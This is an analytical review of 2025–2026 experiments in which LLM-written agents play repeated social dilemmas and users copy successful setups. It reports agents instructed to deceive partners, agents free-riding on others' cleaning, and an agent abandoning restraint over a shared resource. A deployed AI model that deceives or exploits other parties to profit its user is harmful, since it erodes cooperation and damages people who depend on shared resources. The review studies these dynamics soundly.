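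Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the final numbers of agents are weaker evidence than the cooperation rates. Rounding also hides small differences in score. A type with two agents normally gains a third only if it scores about 12% above average, so the unchanged numbers at 25% do not show that all types did equally well.

A separate tournament, in which each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, started with four agents of each of five types: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a program that estimates its opponent's strategy, and a program that plays at random. All three language models cooperated in more than 92% of moves. Gemini and the estimating program finished with six agents each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. After an opponent had exploited it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini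 9%. Forgiveness alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Claude, the most forgiving model, finished between Gemini and GPT-4o mini.

Zúñiga Bolívar sees the same pattern of aggressive Gemini models and cooperative OpenAI models in the May 2026 results. But Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how models behave when told to maximise their score, while the May experiment compared each model's Aggressive strategies with its own Cooperative and Neutral ones. A model can produce few Aggressive equilibria only because it writes poor Aggressive strategies.

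### Why two players are a favourable case

With two players, an agent that stops cooperating harms only the opponent that defected. In a larger group, it also harms those who cooperated, and they may then stop cooperating too. In Willis and colleagues' many-player games, agents see only the total number of cooperators, not who defected, which makes retaliatory strategies like Tit-for-Tat even harder to apply.

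The payoffs show how precisely agents retaliate in two-player games. With the Default prompt, the Aggressive agents of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3-Max all finished 1,000 rounds about five points ahead of their Cooperative opponents, which is the lead an agent gains by defecting once without an immediate response.

Having only one partner also makes it easier for cooperation to start. In a public goods game played in pairs, with k = 1.5 and 20 rounds, strict conditional cooperators do better than constant defectors once they make up about 3% of users. The threshold is 40% in groups of four and 96% in groups of 64.

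Tirapongprasert and colleagues also compared two and four players, using the same model throughout. When agents could send messages in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent instructed to deceive earned 1.63 points a round and its benevolent partner earned 1.68. Two benevolent agents earned 1.90 each. In the four-player game, agents chose between harvesting apples and cleaning, which kept the shared resource productive but earned the cleaner nothing. When these agents could send messages, a single deceptive agent earned 7.13 a round and its three benevolent partners earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the gap was smaller, at 3.76 to 2.14.

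This comparison fits the argument about retaliation but does not isolate retaliation's effect, because the two games differ in more than the number of players. The four-player figures also compare agents within one group, where a free-rider naturally scores higher than the others. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not simulate copying in that game.

Cooperation doesn't always win in two-player games either. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write three types of program that could read their opponent's code. One type had to maximise its payoff without deception, one could deceive, and one had no instruction beyond maximising its payoff. The researchers then used the replicator equation to calculate which type would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could form a stable population, depending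 on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and lose points when their opponent takes coins of their colour, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that simple reciprocal strategies are harder to program for a game that involves movement and timing.

### An open conflict with the many-player results

In a May paper, Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with the many-player experiment by Willis and colleagues, in which Selfish agents took over in larger groups. The paper leaves open whether the copying rule or the "population scale" explains the difference. That phrase could mean group size or the number of users, and the experiments differ in both. Zúñiga Bolívar had 12 users whose agents played in pairs, while Willis and colleagues had 512 users whose agents played in groups of four or 64.

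The larger number of users probably does not explain why the Selfish agents did better. With GPT-4o's payoffs, aggressive agents gain an advantage once more than 67% of users choose them in a population of 12, but the threshold rises to about 76% in a very large population. As in the public goods game, a small population favours defectors because no agent can be paired with itself.

The copying rule is also unlikely to explain the difference on its own, since both the Moran process and the Fermi rule favour setups that earn more. Group size is a more plausible explanation, because the threshold for conditional cooperators rises quickly with each extra partner. Game length could also matter. Agents played 1,000 rounds in pairs but only 20 in the larger groups, so they had less time in groups to recover what they lost by cooperating first.

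## February 2026: selfish agents win in most many-player games

On 18 February 2026, Willis and colleagues published the first version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, which extends their two-player method to groups of 4 and 64. Agents that put their own users first took over in all three games, except when small groups shared a renewable resource, where cooperative agents won every run. In the abstract, Willis and colleagues warn of a significant risk of poor outcomes for society, particularly when groups are large and cooperation brings relatively little benefit. They add that newer models tend to do worse than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The experiment supports the claim about group size much better than the claims about the benefit of cooperation and newer models.

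### From words to code

As in the two-player experiment, a model receives an attitude and writes a strategy in words, which is then translated into a program that plays without the model. The attitude here is either Collective or Exploitative (the first version's name for Selfish). Each model now translates its own strategies, whereas GPT-4o previously translated all of them, so coding skill can affect the results.

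Language models that choose their moves one at a time can miss simple patterns, such as an opponent that copies them. Round-by-round play therefore tests how well a model interprets past moves as well as how it handles the dilemma. Describing the strategy in words first lets the model settle on it before writing code.

Because the programs are fixed, a developer can also read one, run it against any sequence of moves and reject it before release. But a program that looks reasonable on its own can do badly in a group, so someone has to run several hundred programs together to see how they behave. For example, a program that contributes only if half the others did will sustain cooperation among similar programs but contribute almost nothing where most agents defect.

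The simulation is practical because programs choose the moves. In each generation, 512 agents each play four games of 20 rounds, for a total of 40,960 moves. A run of 200 generations has more than eight million moves, and having a model choose each one would take as many separate calls.

Agents cannot communicate, so they cannot agree on who should contribute. This is a serious handicap in the collective risk dilemma, where the best outcome requires exactly half the group to contribute. Agents also cannot recognise partners from earlier games, so they cannot build reputations as agents do in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game. According to the February prompt, players see everyone's past actions within a game, which would in principle let a program identify a persistent defector. In the revised version, agents see only the number of cooperators.

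### How the setups competed

Willis and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, a LLaMA model and a Mistral model. With two attitudes each, users could choose among twelve setups. The selection procedure was as follows:

1. The agents of 512 users play in groups of 4 or 64, with four games for each agent.
2. The 64 users with the highest payoffs keep their setups.
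3. The other 448 users copy a setup, with a probability proportional to its user's payoff.
4. Mutation, at a rate of 10%, replaces some setups at random.
5. The process repeats until one setup has 75% of users or 200 generations have passed. In the second case, the most common setup wins.

Keeping the top 64 users favours defectors more than proportional copying alone would. Suppose half the users have agents that always contribute to the public goods game and half have agents that never do, in groups of four with k = 2. The highest payoffs go to defectors grouped with many contributors, so on average fewer than one of the 64 users kept would have a contributing agent. Before mutation, the contributors' share would fall from 50% to about 37% in one generation, compared with 42% under proportional copying.

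Mutation works in the other direction, and a 10% rate is high. If a tenth of users get a random setup in every generation, a setup can hold a 75% share only if it earns over 50% more than the average of the other eleven, ignoring the protected users. Such a large lead is unlikely because exploitative setups from different models often behave alike. No setup reached 75% in the runs with groups of four, so a win in those runs means only that a setup was the most common after 200 generations.

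### Who won, and what it cost

Willis and colleagues ran each combination of game and group size 100 times.

| Game | Winner, n = 4 | Welfare efficiency, n = 4 | Winner, n = 64 | Welfare efficiency, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative | 20% | Exploitative | 12% |
| Collective risk | Exploitative | 52% | Exploitative | 20% |
| Common pool resource | Collective | 73% | Exploitative | 5% |

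*The attitude shown won all 100 runs.*

If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would win about half the runs, since six of the twelve setups are Collective, so chance in copying cannot explain these results. The results are weaker evidence on whether the same models would write similar strategies if asked again.

Some Exploitative wins were worse than others. In the collective risk dilemma with four agents, a score of 52% means an average payoff of about 1.66 a round. Universal defection would give 1 and full cooperation 2, so these groups reached the threshold fairly often. With 64 agents, the score was 20%, which is lower than universal defection would give. It implies that about six agents contributed in a typical round, to no effect.

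Agents in the public goods game ended up with about 1.2 units a round in small groups and 1.12 in large ones, compared with 2 under full cooperation. Mutation probably accounts for some of the remaining contributions, because it keeps giving users a Collective attitude no matter how badly that attitude performs.

The difference is largest in the resource game. Over 20 rounds, groups of four harvested nearly eight times the starting stock, while groups of 64 harvested only about one and a half times. Full cooperation would have yielded ten times the starting stock, and taking everything in the first round would have yielded just the starting stock.

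Collective setups reportedly won all 100 runs with small groups in this game, but an appendix shows a sample run of the same game and group size in which Exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most common setup after 200 generations. That run cannot be one of the 100. Either it used different settings or one of the two reports is wrong, so the result for small groups is somewhat uncertain.

### Why consistent defectors spread

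Users copy a combination of model and attitude rather than a particular program, so a combination spreads according to how well its programs do on average. If some of a model's Exploitative programs contribute to encourage others to do the same, they lower that average. A model whose Exploitative programs all defect avoids this loss.

The loss is considerable in large groups. Suppose 12% of all moves in the public goods game are contributions, with 64 agents and k = 2. An agent that never contributes earns about 1.24 a round. One that contributes in a fifth of the rounds earns about 1.05, unless its contributions lead others to contribute more, which rarely happens in a group of 64. Under proportional copying alone, the ratio of consistent defectors to occasional contributors would grow more than fivefold within ten generations.

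In the two-player games, by contrast, retaliation lowered the payoff from consistent defection. In a large group, the main harm from defection appears only once most users have adopted it, and by then it affects every user.

### Why cooperation survived in the small resource game

A calculation with the simplest strategies gives a likely reason. Four agents harvest for 20 rounds from a stock that starts at 100 units. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects, and its total harvest depends on its three partners' strategies.

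| Partners that cooperate | Harvest if the agent cooperates | Harvest if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 288 |
| 2 | 144 | 78 |
| 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 0 | 19 | 25 |

A lone defector does better over 20 rounds because the stock starts full and takes time to shrink. A second defector ruins the stock and loses almost half of what it could have harvested by cooperating. If half the users have agents that cooperate, those agents harvest 102 units on average, while defectors harvest 83. In the public goods game, by contrast, a defector earns more whatever its partners do.

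In this simplified version, cooperators do better than defectors when they make up between about 14% and 84% of a large population. Copying then leads to a mix with 84% cooperators, and random groups from that mix would score about 73%. The match with the experiment's result is partly luck, since many of the models' programs react to what happens in the game, and mutation disturbs the mix. But the simplified version does show that cooperation can survive in this game without retaliation.

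The protection disappears in groups of 64. An agent that defects doubles its own share of each harvest but reduces the group's total over 20 rounds by less than a tenth. Agents that always defect therefore earn nearly twice as much as those that always cooperate, whatever the mix of agents, and copying spreads them until the stock collapses. Of the three games, the resource game had the best outcome in small groups and the worst in large ones.

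### Does a larger benefit from cooperation help?

The claim that the risk grows as the relative benefit of cooperation shrinks rests on a comparison between games. In the resource game, agents earn ten times as much when they all cooperate as when they all defect, but in the other two games they earn only twice as much. Collective setups won only in the resource game, which fits the claim.

The size of the benefit from cooperation fits the results for large groups less well. Cooperation in the resource game is still worth ten times as much as defection when n = 64, yet Exploitative setups won every run. The games also differ in other ways. Only the resource game carries damage over from one round to the next, and it is the only one in which a second defector in a group of four ruins the first. The size of the benefit also doesn't explain why small groups scored 20% in the public goods game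 and 52% in the collective risk dilemma, since full cooperation yields twice the payoff of universal defection in both.

A direct test would vary k within one game. Willis and colleagues raised k from 2 to 3 in the public goods game, but only in self-play. They mixed one model's Collective and Exploitative strategies in different proportions and measured welfare, without simulating imitation. The results hardly changed, so they infer that the models' behaviour is not sensitive to k.

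Willis and colleagues did not run the selection procedure with k = 3, so it is unclear how selection would respond. Similar scores mean that agents contributed about as often as before, but each contribution now added 2 units to the group's total instead of 1. Proportional copying depends on the ratios between payoffs, and these change when everyone's payoff rises. If half the users start with agents that always contribute, in groups of four, one round of copying reduces their share to 47% with k = 3, compared with 42% with k = 2. In groups of 64, it falls to 38% instead of 34%. A larger k should therefore slow the spread of defection but would not stop it on its own.

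The experiment kept k at 2, so the marginal return in the public goods game fell as the groups grew. The abstract's two conditions, a smaller relative benefit of cooperation and larger groups, therefore changed together. Runs with 64 agents and k = 32 would have kept the marginal return at 0.5 and shown how much of the harm came from the number of partners.

Other experiments varied the benefit directly, but without selection. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three agents play a ten-round public goods game in which the language model chose every move. Contributing 10 units cost the contributor a net 6.3 units when the multiplier was 1.1, 3.3 when it was 2 and 0.3 when it was 2.9. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more as the multiplier rose, in both English and Vietnamese, though contributions fell towards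 the end. Each average comes from only six to ten games.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no such pattern with seven agents. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 20%, 27% and 7% at those multipliers, so it gave least when contributions were worth most. The figures for 1.2 and 2.5 come from single runs, so the drop to 7% is only weak evidence that raising the multiplier is harmful. Still, it suggests that models may not respond to a larger benefit in the way the theory assumes.

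### Do newer models do worse?

The claim about newer models concerns strategies written for users who put their own gain first. It is hard to establish because the six models came from six different companies, so any effect of age is mixed up with differences between companies in training, size and coding skill.

Newer models also tend to reason more before they answer, and two studies from 2025 linked reasoning to free-riding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave each agent 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and let it choose between a group with rewards and punishments and one without. They counted contributing five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

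| Model | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The five reasoning versions contributed less than the four other models, but all five came from OpenAI. Among the three o3-mini versions, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning. The high-reasoning version and o1-preview had only one run each.

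In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) made a better comparison by pairing models from the same company. Each model played a single-round, four-player public goods game 100 times, with k = 2.

| Company | Model without extended reasoning | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% contributed | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
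| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | Same model with extended thinking: 93% |

Anthropic's pair comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning, because it is one model with extended thinking off or on. It shows the smallest drop of the four pairs. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning in steps. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%, so reasoning can make a large difference within one model too. But GPT-4o helped choose the steps, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest". The added steps may have given the model a goal as well as more reasoning.

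In repeated games with mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points over ten rounds, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. A user who compared results within a mixed group would see a reason to switch to o1, even though the group would earn much less if everyone switched.

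The February results only partly fit this pattern. DeepSeek R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's single-round game, but it was the most robust of the six models in self-play in the February public goods game. The two findings are compatible because a contribution in a single round cannot influence anyone, while over 20 rounds a conditional cooperator can benefit if enough others respond. Reasoning may lead a model to defect in the single-round game and to write a sensible conditional strategy for the repeated one.

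Later studies make it harder to attribute defection to reasoning alone. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) caution that model generations also differ in training data, size and safety tuning. They tested both generations in a game where cooperating is always the player's best choice. The reasoning models cooperated almost every time, while the older models did so less reliably. Some of the older models' choices in social dilemmas may therefore reflect a poor grasp of the incentives rather than a settled preference for cooperation.

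The broadest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games, and found no common trend in cooperation. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models cooperated more, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 29% for 2.5 and 57% for 3. Switching on reasoning made almost no difference to how often Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation did.

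Even these trends depend on the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8% of the time in Affonso's games but contributed in all 100 of Li and Shirado's. The prompts, opponents and number of rounds all differed, so a model's rate in one experiment doesn't reliably predict its rate in another.

None of these comparisons quite tests the February abstract's claim, because they mostly measure what models do without an instruction to be selfish. When Huynh and colleagues gave such an instruction, their three models, all from 2024, contributed at most about 2% of the time, so newer models could hardly contribute less. If newer models do produce worse outcomes for selfish users, the difference probably lies in how their strategies respond to other agents over a repeated game. Finding it would require comparing each company's older and newer models under the same Exploitative instruction.

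## May 2026: the experiment revised, and what survived

In May 2026, Willis and colleagues presented a revised version of the experiment at a workshop of the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). The result for large groups held. With 64 agents per game, Selfish setups spread in all three games and welfare efficiency was 23% or less. Small groups did far better than in February, often while Selfish setups were in the majority.

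Willis and colleagues also dropped the abstract's claims that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes and that the risk grows as the relative benefit of cooperation shrinks. The February data had given neither claim much support.

### What changed

| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini |
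| Attitudes | Collective and Exploitative, one word each | Collective and Selfish, four synonyms each |
| Copying | Top 64 users keep their setups, the rest copy in proportion to payoff | Fermi rule with β = 1 |
| Mutation | 10% | 0.25% per gene (the papers' term for what users copy) |
| Length of a run | Up to 200 generations | 2,000 generations |
| Reported result | Most common setup at the end | Average shares over the last 100 generations |

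In both versions, the agents of 512 users play four games per generation in groups of 4 or 64, with k = 2.

The synonyms address a weakness that Willis and colleagues had acknowledged. In February, each attitude was described by a single undefined word, so the results could have depended on a model's associations with a word such as "exploitative".

Copying now changes the population more slowly than before. In the earlier example, users played the public goods game in groups of four and were evenly split between constant contributors and constant defectors. February's rule cut the contributors' share from 50% to about 37% in one generation. The Fermi rule, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, cuts it to 47% if β = 1 and to 39% if β = 4.

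Rarer mutation makes the final shares more sensitive to small differences in payoff. In February, a setup had to earn over 50% more than the average of its rivals to hold three-quarters of users. Suppose 0.25% of users pick one of two attitudes at random each generation, and one attitude earns more by 1% of the payoff range. In a large population, that attitude settles at 81% of users if β = 1 and at 94% if β = 4. A large majority for one attitude may therefore reflect only a slight payoff advantage, and its size does not measure how much welfare the population has lost.

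### How the strategies behave before any copying

Willis and colleagues also examine the programs themselves, before users start to copy each other. They run each program through every possible history of a five-round game with three partners and record how often it cooperates in each situation. They call the result the program's "fingerprint". In February, each fingerprint had 961 cooperation rates. A single dimension, roughly how often a program cooperates overall, accounted for 65.5% of the variation between programs. Another 9% came mainly from how programs respond when more of their partners cooperate.

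Fingerprints show how much an attitude changes a model's behaviour. Willis and colleagues divide the distance between a model's average Collective program and its average Exploitative program by the typical spread within each set. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was 1.4 in the public goods game and 1.6 in the collective risk dilemma, but only 0.6 in the common pool resource game. None of the other five models scored higher than Claude in the resource game, so a user's change of attitude in that game may have had little effect on the agent's behaviour.

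Claude's Exploitative programs were also very similar to each other. In the public goods game, the average distance between two of them was 0.2 times the distance expected between random fingerprints, compared with 1.5 times for its Collective programs. Willis and colleagues describe them as a narrow template that defects consistently, which helps explain why this setup won so often in February.

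The self-play tests used groups of 4 to 256. When all the programs were Exploitative, Claude's never contributed to the public good, while DeepSeek R1's still achieved good welfare. In the resource game, every model did worse as groups grew, but only Claude's Collective programs reached the best outcome at every group size.

GPT-5 Mini did very badly in the collective risk dilemma in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its programs cooperated on a fixed schedule. For example, even-numbered agents would cooperate in even rounds and defect whenever others did not keep to the schedule. The prompt had ruled out such arrangements, and the other programs were not written to account for them.

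Self-play doesn't show which setup will spread, because that depends on which earns more in mixed groups. Two invented programs for the public goods game illustrate this. The Collective program contributes in the first round and continues while at least half of its partners contributed in the previous round. The Selfish program also contributes in the first round, but continues only if all its partners contributed in the previous round, and it always defects in the last round.

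Four of these Selfish programs contribute in 19 of 20 rounds, for a welfare efficiency of 95%. In a group of 64 with one constant defector, the other 63 contribute once and then stop, for an efficiency of about 5%. If a minority of the 63 are Collective, they stop only one round later and earn slightly less than the Selfish ones. The same written instructions can lead to almost full cooperation in a small group and almost none in a large one.

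### Results with 4 and 64 agents

The neutral benchmark for the Collective share is 50%.

| Game | Group size | Collective share | Welfare efficiency | Welfare efficiency if all defect | Welfare efficiency in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | 14% | 52% |
| Common pool resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | 0% | 73% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | 0% | 12% |
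| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | 24% | 20% |
| Common pool resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | 0% | 5% |

The Collective share was above neutral only when small groups shared a renewable resource, and then only slightly. Welfare depended much more on group size than on the Collective share. The share was 18% in the collective risk dilemma with four agents and 19% in the resource game with 64, but the first population did fairly well and the second lost most of what it could have harvested.

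In the public goods game, agents in groups of four contributed in 65% of moves, although only 40% of users had a Collective attitude. Even if Collective agents contributed every time, Selfish agents must have contributed in at least 42% of their own moves. In groups of 64, agents contributed in only 4% of moves, although 11% of users had a Collective attitude, so even Collective agents mostly defected.

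Small groups in the collective risk dilemma earned an average of 1.75 units per agent per round, compared with 1 under universal defection and 2 under full cooperation. To earn that much, they must have reached the threshold in at least about half of all rounds. In groups of 64, one or two agents contributed in a typical round, which had no effect. These groups scored higher than in February only because they wasted fewer contributions.

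In the resource game, groups of four harvested 9.6 times the starting stock over 20 rounds, close to the ten times that full cooperation would yield. Groups of 64 harvested 2.4 times the starting stock, which is better than in February but still poor.

Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with 16 games per generation instead of four, and all shares and scores stayed within two percentage points of the main results. In these runs, Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini was the most common setup in large groups in two games, with 66% of users in the public goods game and 79% in the collective risk dilemma. In the large-group resource game, 31% of users chose it and 36% chose Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5.

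Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model in both versions. Its Exploitative setup won all 100 large-group runs of the public goods game in February, but in May its Selfish setup held 6% of users in that game. A model's success therefore depends on its competitors and the prompts, so neither version is a reliable guide to which company's model users would adopt.

### Stronger and weaker responses to payoffs

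Willis and colleagues also varied the selection strength, β. Each cell gives the Collective share, followed by welfare efficiency.

| Game | Group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 53% / 71% | 40% / 65% | 18% / 49% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 26% / 67% | 18% / 57% | 24% / 56% |
| Common pool resource | 4 | 61% / 83% | 56% / 91% | 12% / 94% |
| Public goods | 64 | 23% / 19% | 11% / 4% | 4% / 1% |
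| Collective risk | 64 | 24% / 26% | 9% / 23% | 3% / 24% |
| Common pool resource | 64 | 36% / 24% | 19% / 15% | 6% / 8% |

Large groups had poor outcomes whatever the value of β. Welfare efficiency never exceeded 26%, and the Collective share was well below neutral even at low β, when users barely responded to payoffs. In the public goods and resource games, large groups did worse as users responded more strongly. With β = 4, Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini had 86% of users in the public goods game and agents contributed in about 1% of moves, so its programs must have defected almost all the time.

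In small groups, a stronger response to payoffs lowered welfare in the public goods game but raised it in the resource game. With β = 4, the Collective share in the resource game was 12%, one of the lowest among small groups, but welfare efficiency was 94%, the highest in the experiment. 87% of users chose Selfish Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Agents that cooperate in every round reach a welfare efficiency of about 95%, so these Selfish agents must have taken the smaller harvest nearly every time. If every Selfish agent had always taken the larger harvest, and every Collective agent the smaller one, welfare efficiency would have been about 3%.

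A Selfish attitude therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a poor outcome. A capable model may write much the same program under either attitude, because preserving a small shared resource earns its user the most. In the 16-game runs with β = 1, 84% of users in the small resource game used Gemini, split evenly between Collective and Selfish, which fits this reading. Users in these simulations were in effect selecting a model, and the attitude they gave it hardly mattered, so the 56% Collective share in the main results is weak evidence that a Collective attitude has an advantage.

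Gentler copying explains only part of why small groups did so much better than in February. Copying in the runs with β = 4 is about as strong as under February's rule, yet the score in the public goods game was still 49%, compared with 20% in February. The new models and prompts probably produced more programs that cooperate with willing partners. The improvement may also be partly because the top 64 users in February kept their exact programs as well as their setups, so an unusually effective defector could survive for many generations.

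### Lucky groups or conditional cooperation?

Willis and colleagues attribute the success of cooperation in the small resource game partly to the size of the payoffs and partly to group selection, in which small groups that happen to contain only Collective agents earn much more than the rest, so their setups spread.

If the effect depended on a few users getting lucky in a given generation, playing more games should weaken it. With 16 games instead of four, an agent's average payoff reflects four times as many groups, which halves the typical effect of luck. The results hardly changed, which counts against lucky streaks as the cause. This does not rule out group selection in general, because playing more games does not change each setup's expected payoff.

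The runs with β = 4 are harder to explain this way. When 12% of users have a Collective attitude, a Collective agent's three partners are all Collective in only about 0.2% of games, yet cooperation was almost complete. If groups of cooperators drove the result, most of those cooperators had a Selfish attitude.

Random grouping alone also cannot sustain agents that always contribute to the public good, although mutation would keep a few in the population. If Collective agents always contributed and Selfish agents never did, the Collective share in groups of four would be about 1% at β = 1 and 4% at β = 0.25. The observed shares were 40% and 53%.

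Conditional cooperation fits these results better. Strict conditional cooperators needed to start with 30% of users to spread over 20 rounds in groups of four, and 95% in groups of 64. Collective setups start with half the users, which is above the first threshold but below the second. The Selfish agents' contributions in small groups also make sense if many of their programs keep contributing as long as their partners do.

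It can even explain why a few Collective users remain in large groups. If each Collective agent contributes in the first round and stops after seeing too few others contribute, it loses so little payoff that mutation would keep the Collective share at about 13% for β = 1 and 4% for β = 4, close to the observed 11% and 4%. The fit is poorer at β = 0.25, where the calculation gives 32% and the experiment 23%. Agents in the experiment also contributed more often than this simple program would, so some must have persisted longer or tried again later.

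*Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* (Zhang and Perc, 2016) compared the two mechanisms more directly. It simulated 400 individuals in lasting groups of 20 that sometimes came into conflict. Individuals knew only the average contribution in their group. When all strategies ignored this information, contributions fell to around zero and stayed there, despite the competition between groups. When strategies could respond to it, contributions dropped from 50% to below 10%, then recovered to about 80%.

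About 90% of individuals eventually used the most successful strategy, which was to give nothing when the group gave little and everything when everyone else gave everything. A more generous strategy, matching the group's average contribution, remained rare. Random mutation kept introducing individuals who contributed unconditionally, which led matchers in their groups to contribute too, and free-riders then profited. Larger groups reduced cooperation in this model too.

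Zhang and Perc's result supports the view that group selection needs conditional strategies to produce cooperation when competition within groups is strong. But their groups last, unlike the random groups of Willis and colleagues, so we should not expect the recovery from 10% to 80% among users who merely copy each other. In the May experiment, groups differ by chance in their mix of programs, and conditional programs turn those differences into large differences in payoff. This can be called group selection, but without the programs' responses it would have little to act on in the public goods game.

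The resource game is a partial exception. In the earlier calculation, agents that never responded to each other still reached a welfare efficiency of about 73% in groups of four. A fairly good outcome there does not require conditional cooperation, though it may account for the rise to 91%. Repeating the selection runs with programs that ignore the other agents' moves would show how much conditional cooperation adds in each game.

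### Untested group sizes, benefits and populations

The selection runs cover only groups of four and 64 agents, so they do not show at what size in between cooperation breaks down. The public goods calculation puts the breakdown below eight agents for strict conditional cooperators that start with half the users. More tolerant programs could sustain cooperation in larger groups, and results may differ in the other two games.

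As in February, k stayed at 2 while the groups grew, so the result applies to services where each contribution produces the same total benefit however many agents join. It may not apply to services like free software, where each contribution benefits every additional participant as much as the first ones.

All the runs had 512 users. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the number of users can matter when group size stays the same. In its version of the collective risk dilemma, six agents start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, they lose all the units they have kept with a probability called the risk. A language model chose every move, and users then copied each other's choice of model under the Fermi rule.

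With only six users, all playing in the same group, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed its fair share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. It therefore earned slightly more than its partners but often made the group miss the target. At a risk of 90%, groups under selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone had picked one of the five models at random. With 30 users, at risks of 50% and 90%, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. The favoured model changed from Qwen to Gemini at seven or eight users. At a risk of 10%, copying favoured Qwen in both populations.

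More users thus improved the outcome at the higher risk levels, while larger groups worsened it in the experiment by Willis and colleagues. However, Huynh and colleagues used much stronger selection. They applied β = 1 to payoffs of up to 40 units, equivalent to β = 40 for payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. The winners changed when selection was weak or when one of the five models was unavailable.

### Newer and larger models

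The May experiment used three small models at low reasoning effort. Other models could write quite different programs. In Affonso's comparison, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Larger models might exploit others more effectively, but they might also be better at recognising when cooperation is worthwhile.

Two studies from October 2026 tested newer models, though neither repeated the May experiment. Huynh and colleagues told agents in one condition that only their own final cash payoff mattered, which resembles a Selfish attitude. At a risk of 10%, each of the six agents would keep 36 units on average if none of them contributed, and 20 if the group met the target exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 units each, and Grok 4.20 contributed 37. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-235B contributed 8 and 6. Telling models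 to put their own payoff first does not make them all behave alike, or reliably make them serve the user.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested some of the strongest models of late 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in groups of five. The agents had to discover hidden rules as they played five trials of up to 400 steps. In one game, they could collect apples or clean a river. Cleaning earned the cleaner nothing but let apples grow for everyone. When all five agents used the same model, the number that cleaned usually fell from one trial to the next. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

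When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river even after it detected that others had stopped. It earned far less than it did in a team made up only of Opus 5.5, while the models that cleaned least gained the most from the mixed team. The study did not include users copying each other, but a user who compared these results would have little reason to choose the model that kept cleaning.

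In the other game, the agents shared an orchard in which apples regrew only if other apples remained nearby. Every team stripped the orchard bare in every trial, though a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents made it last much longer than the other teams did. In the mixed team, Claude soon gave up on restraint and wrote in its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

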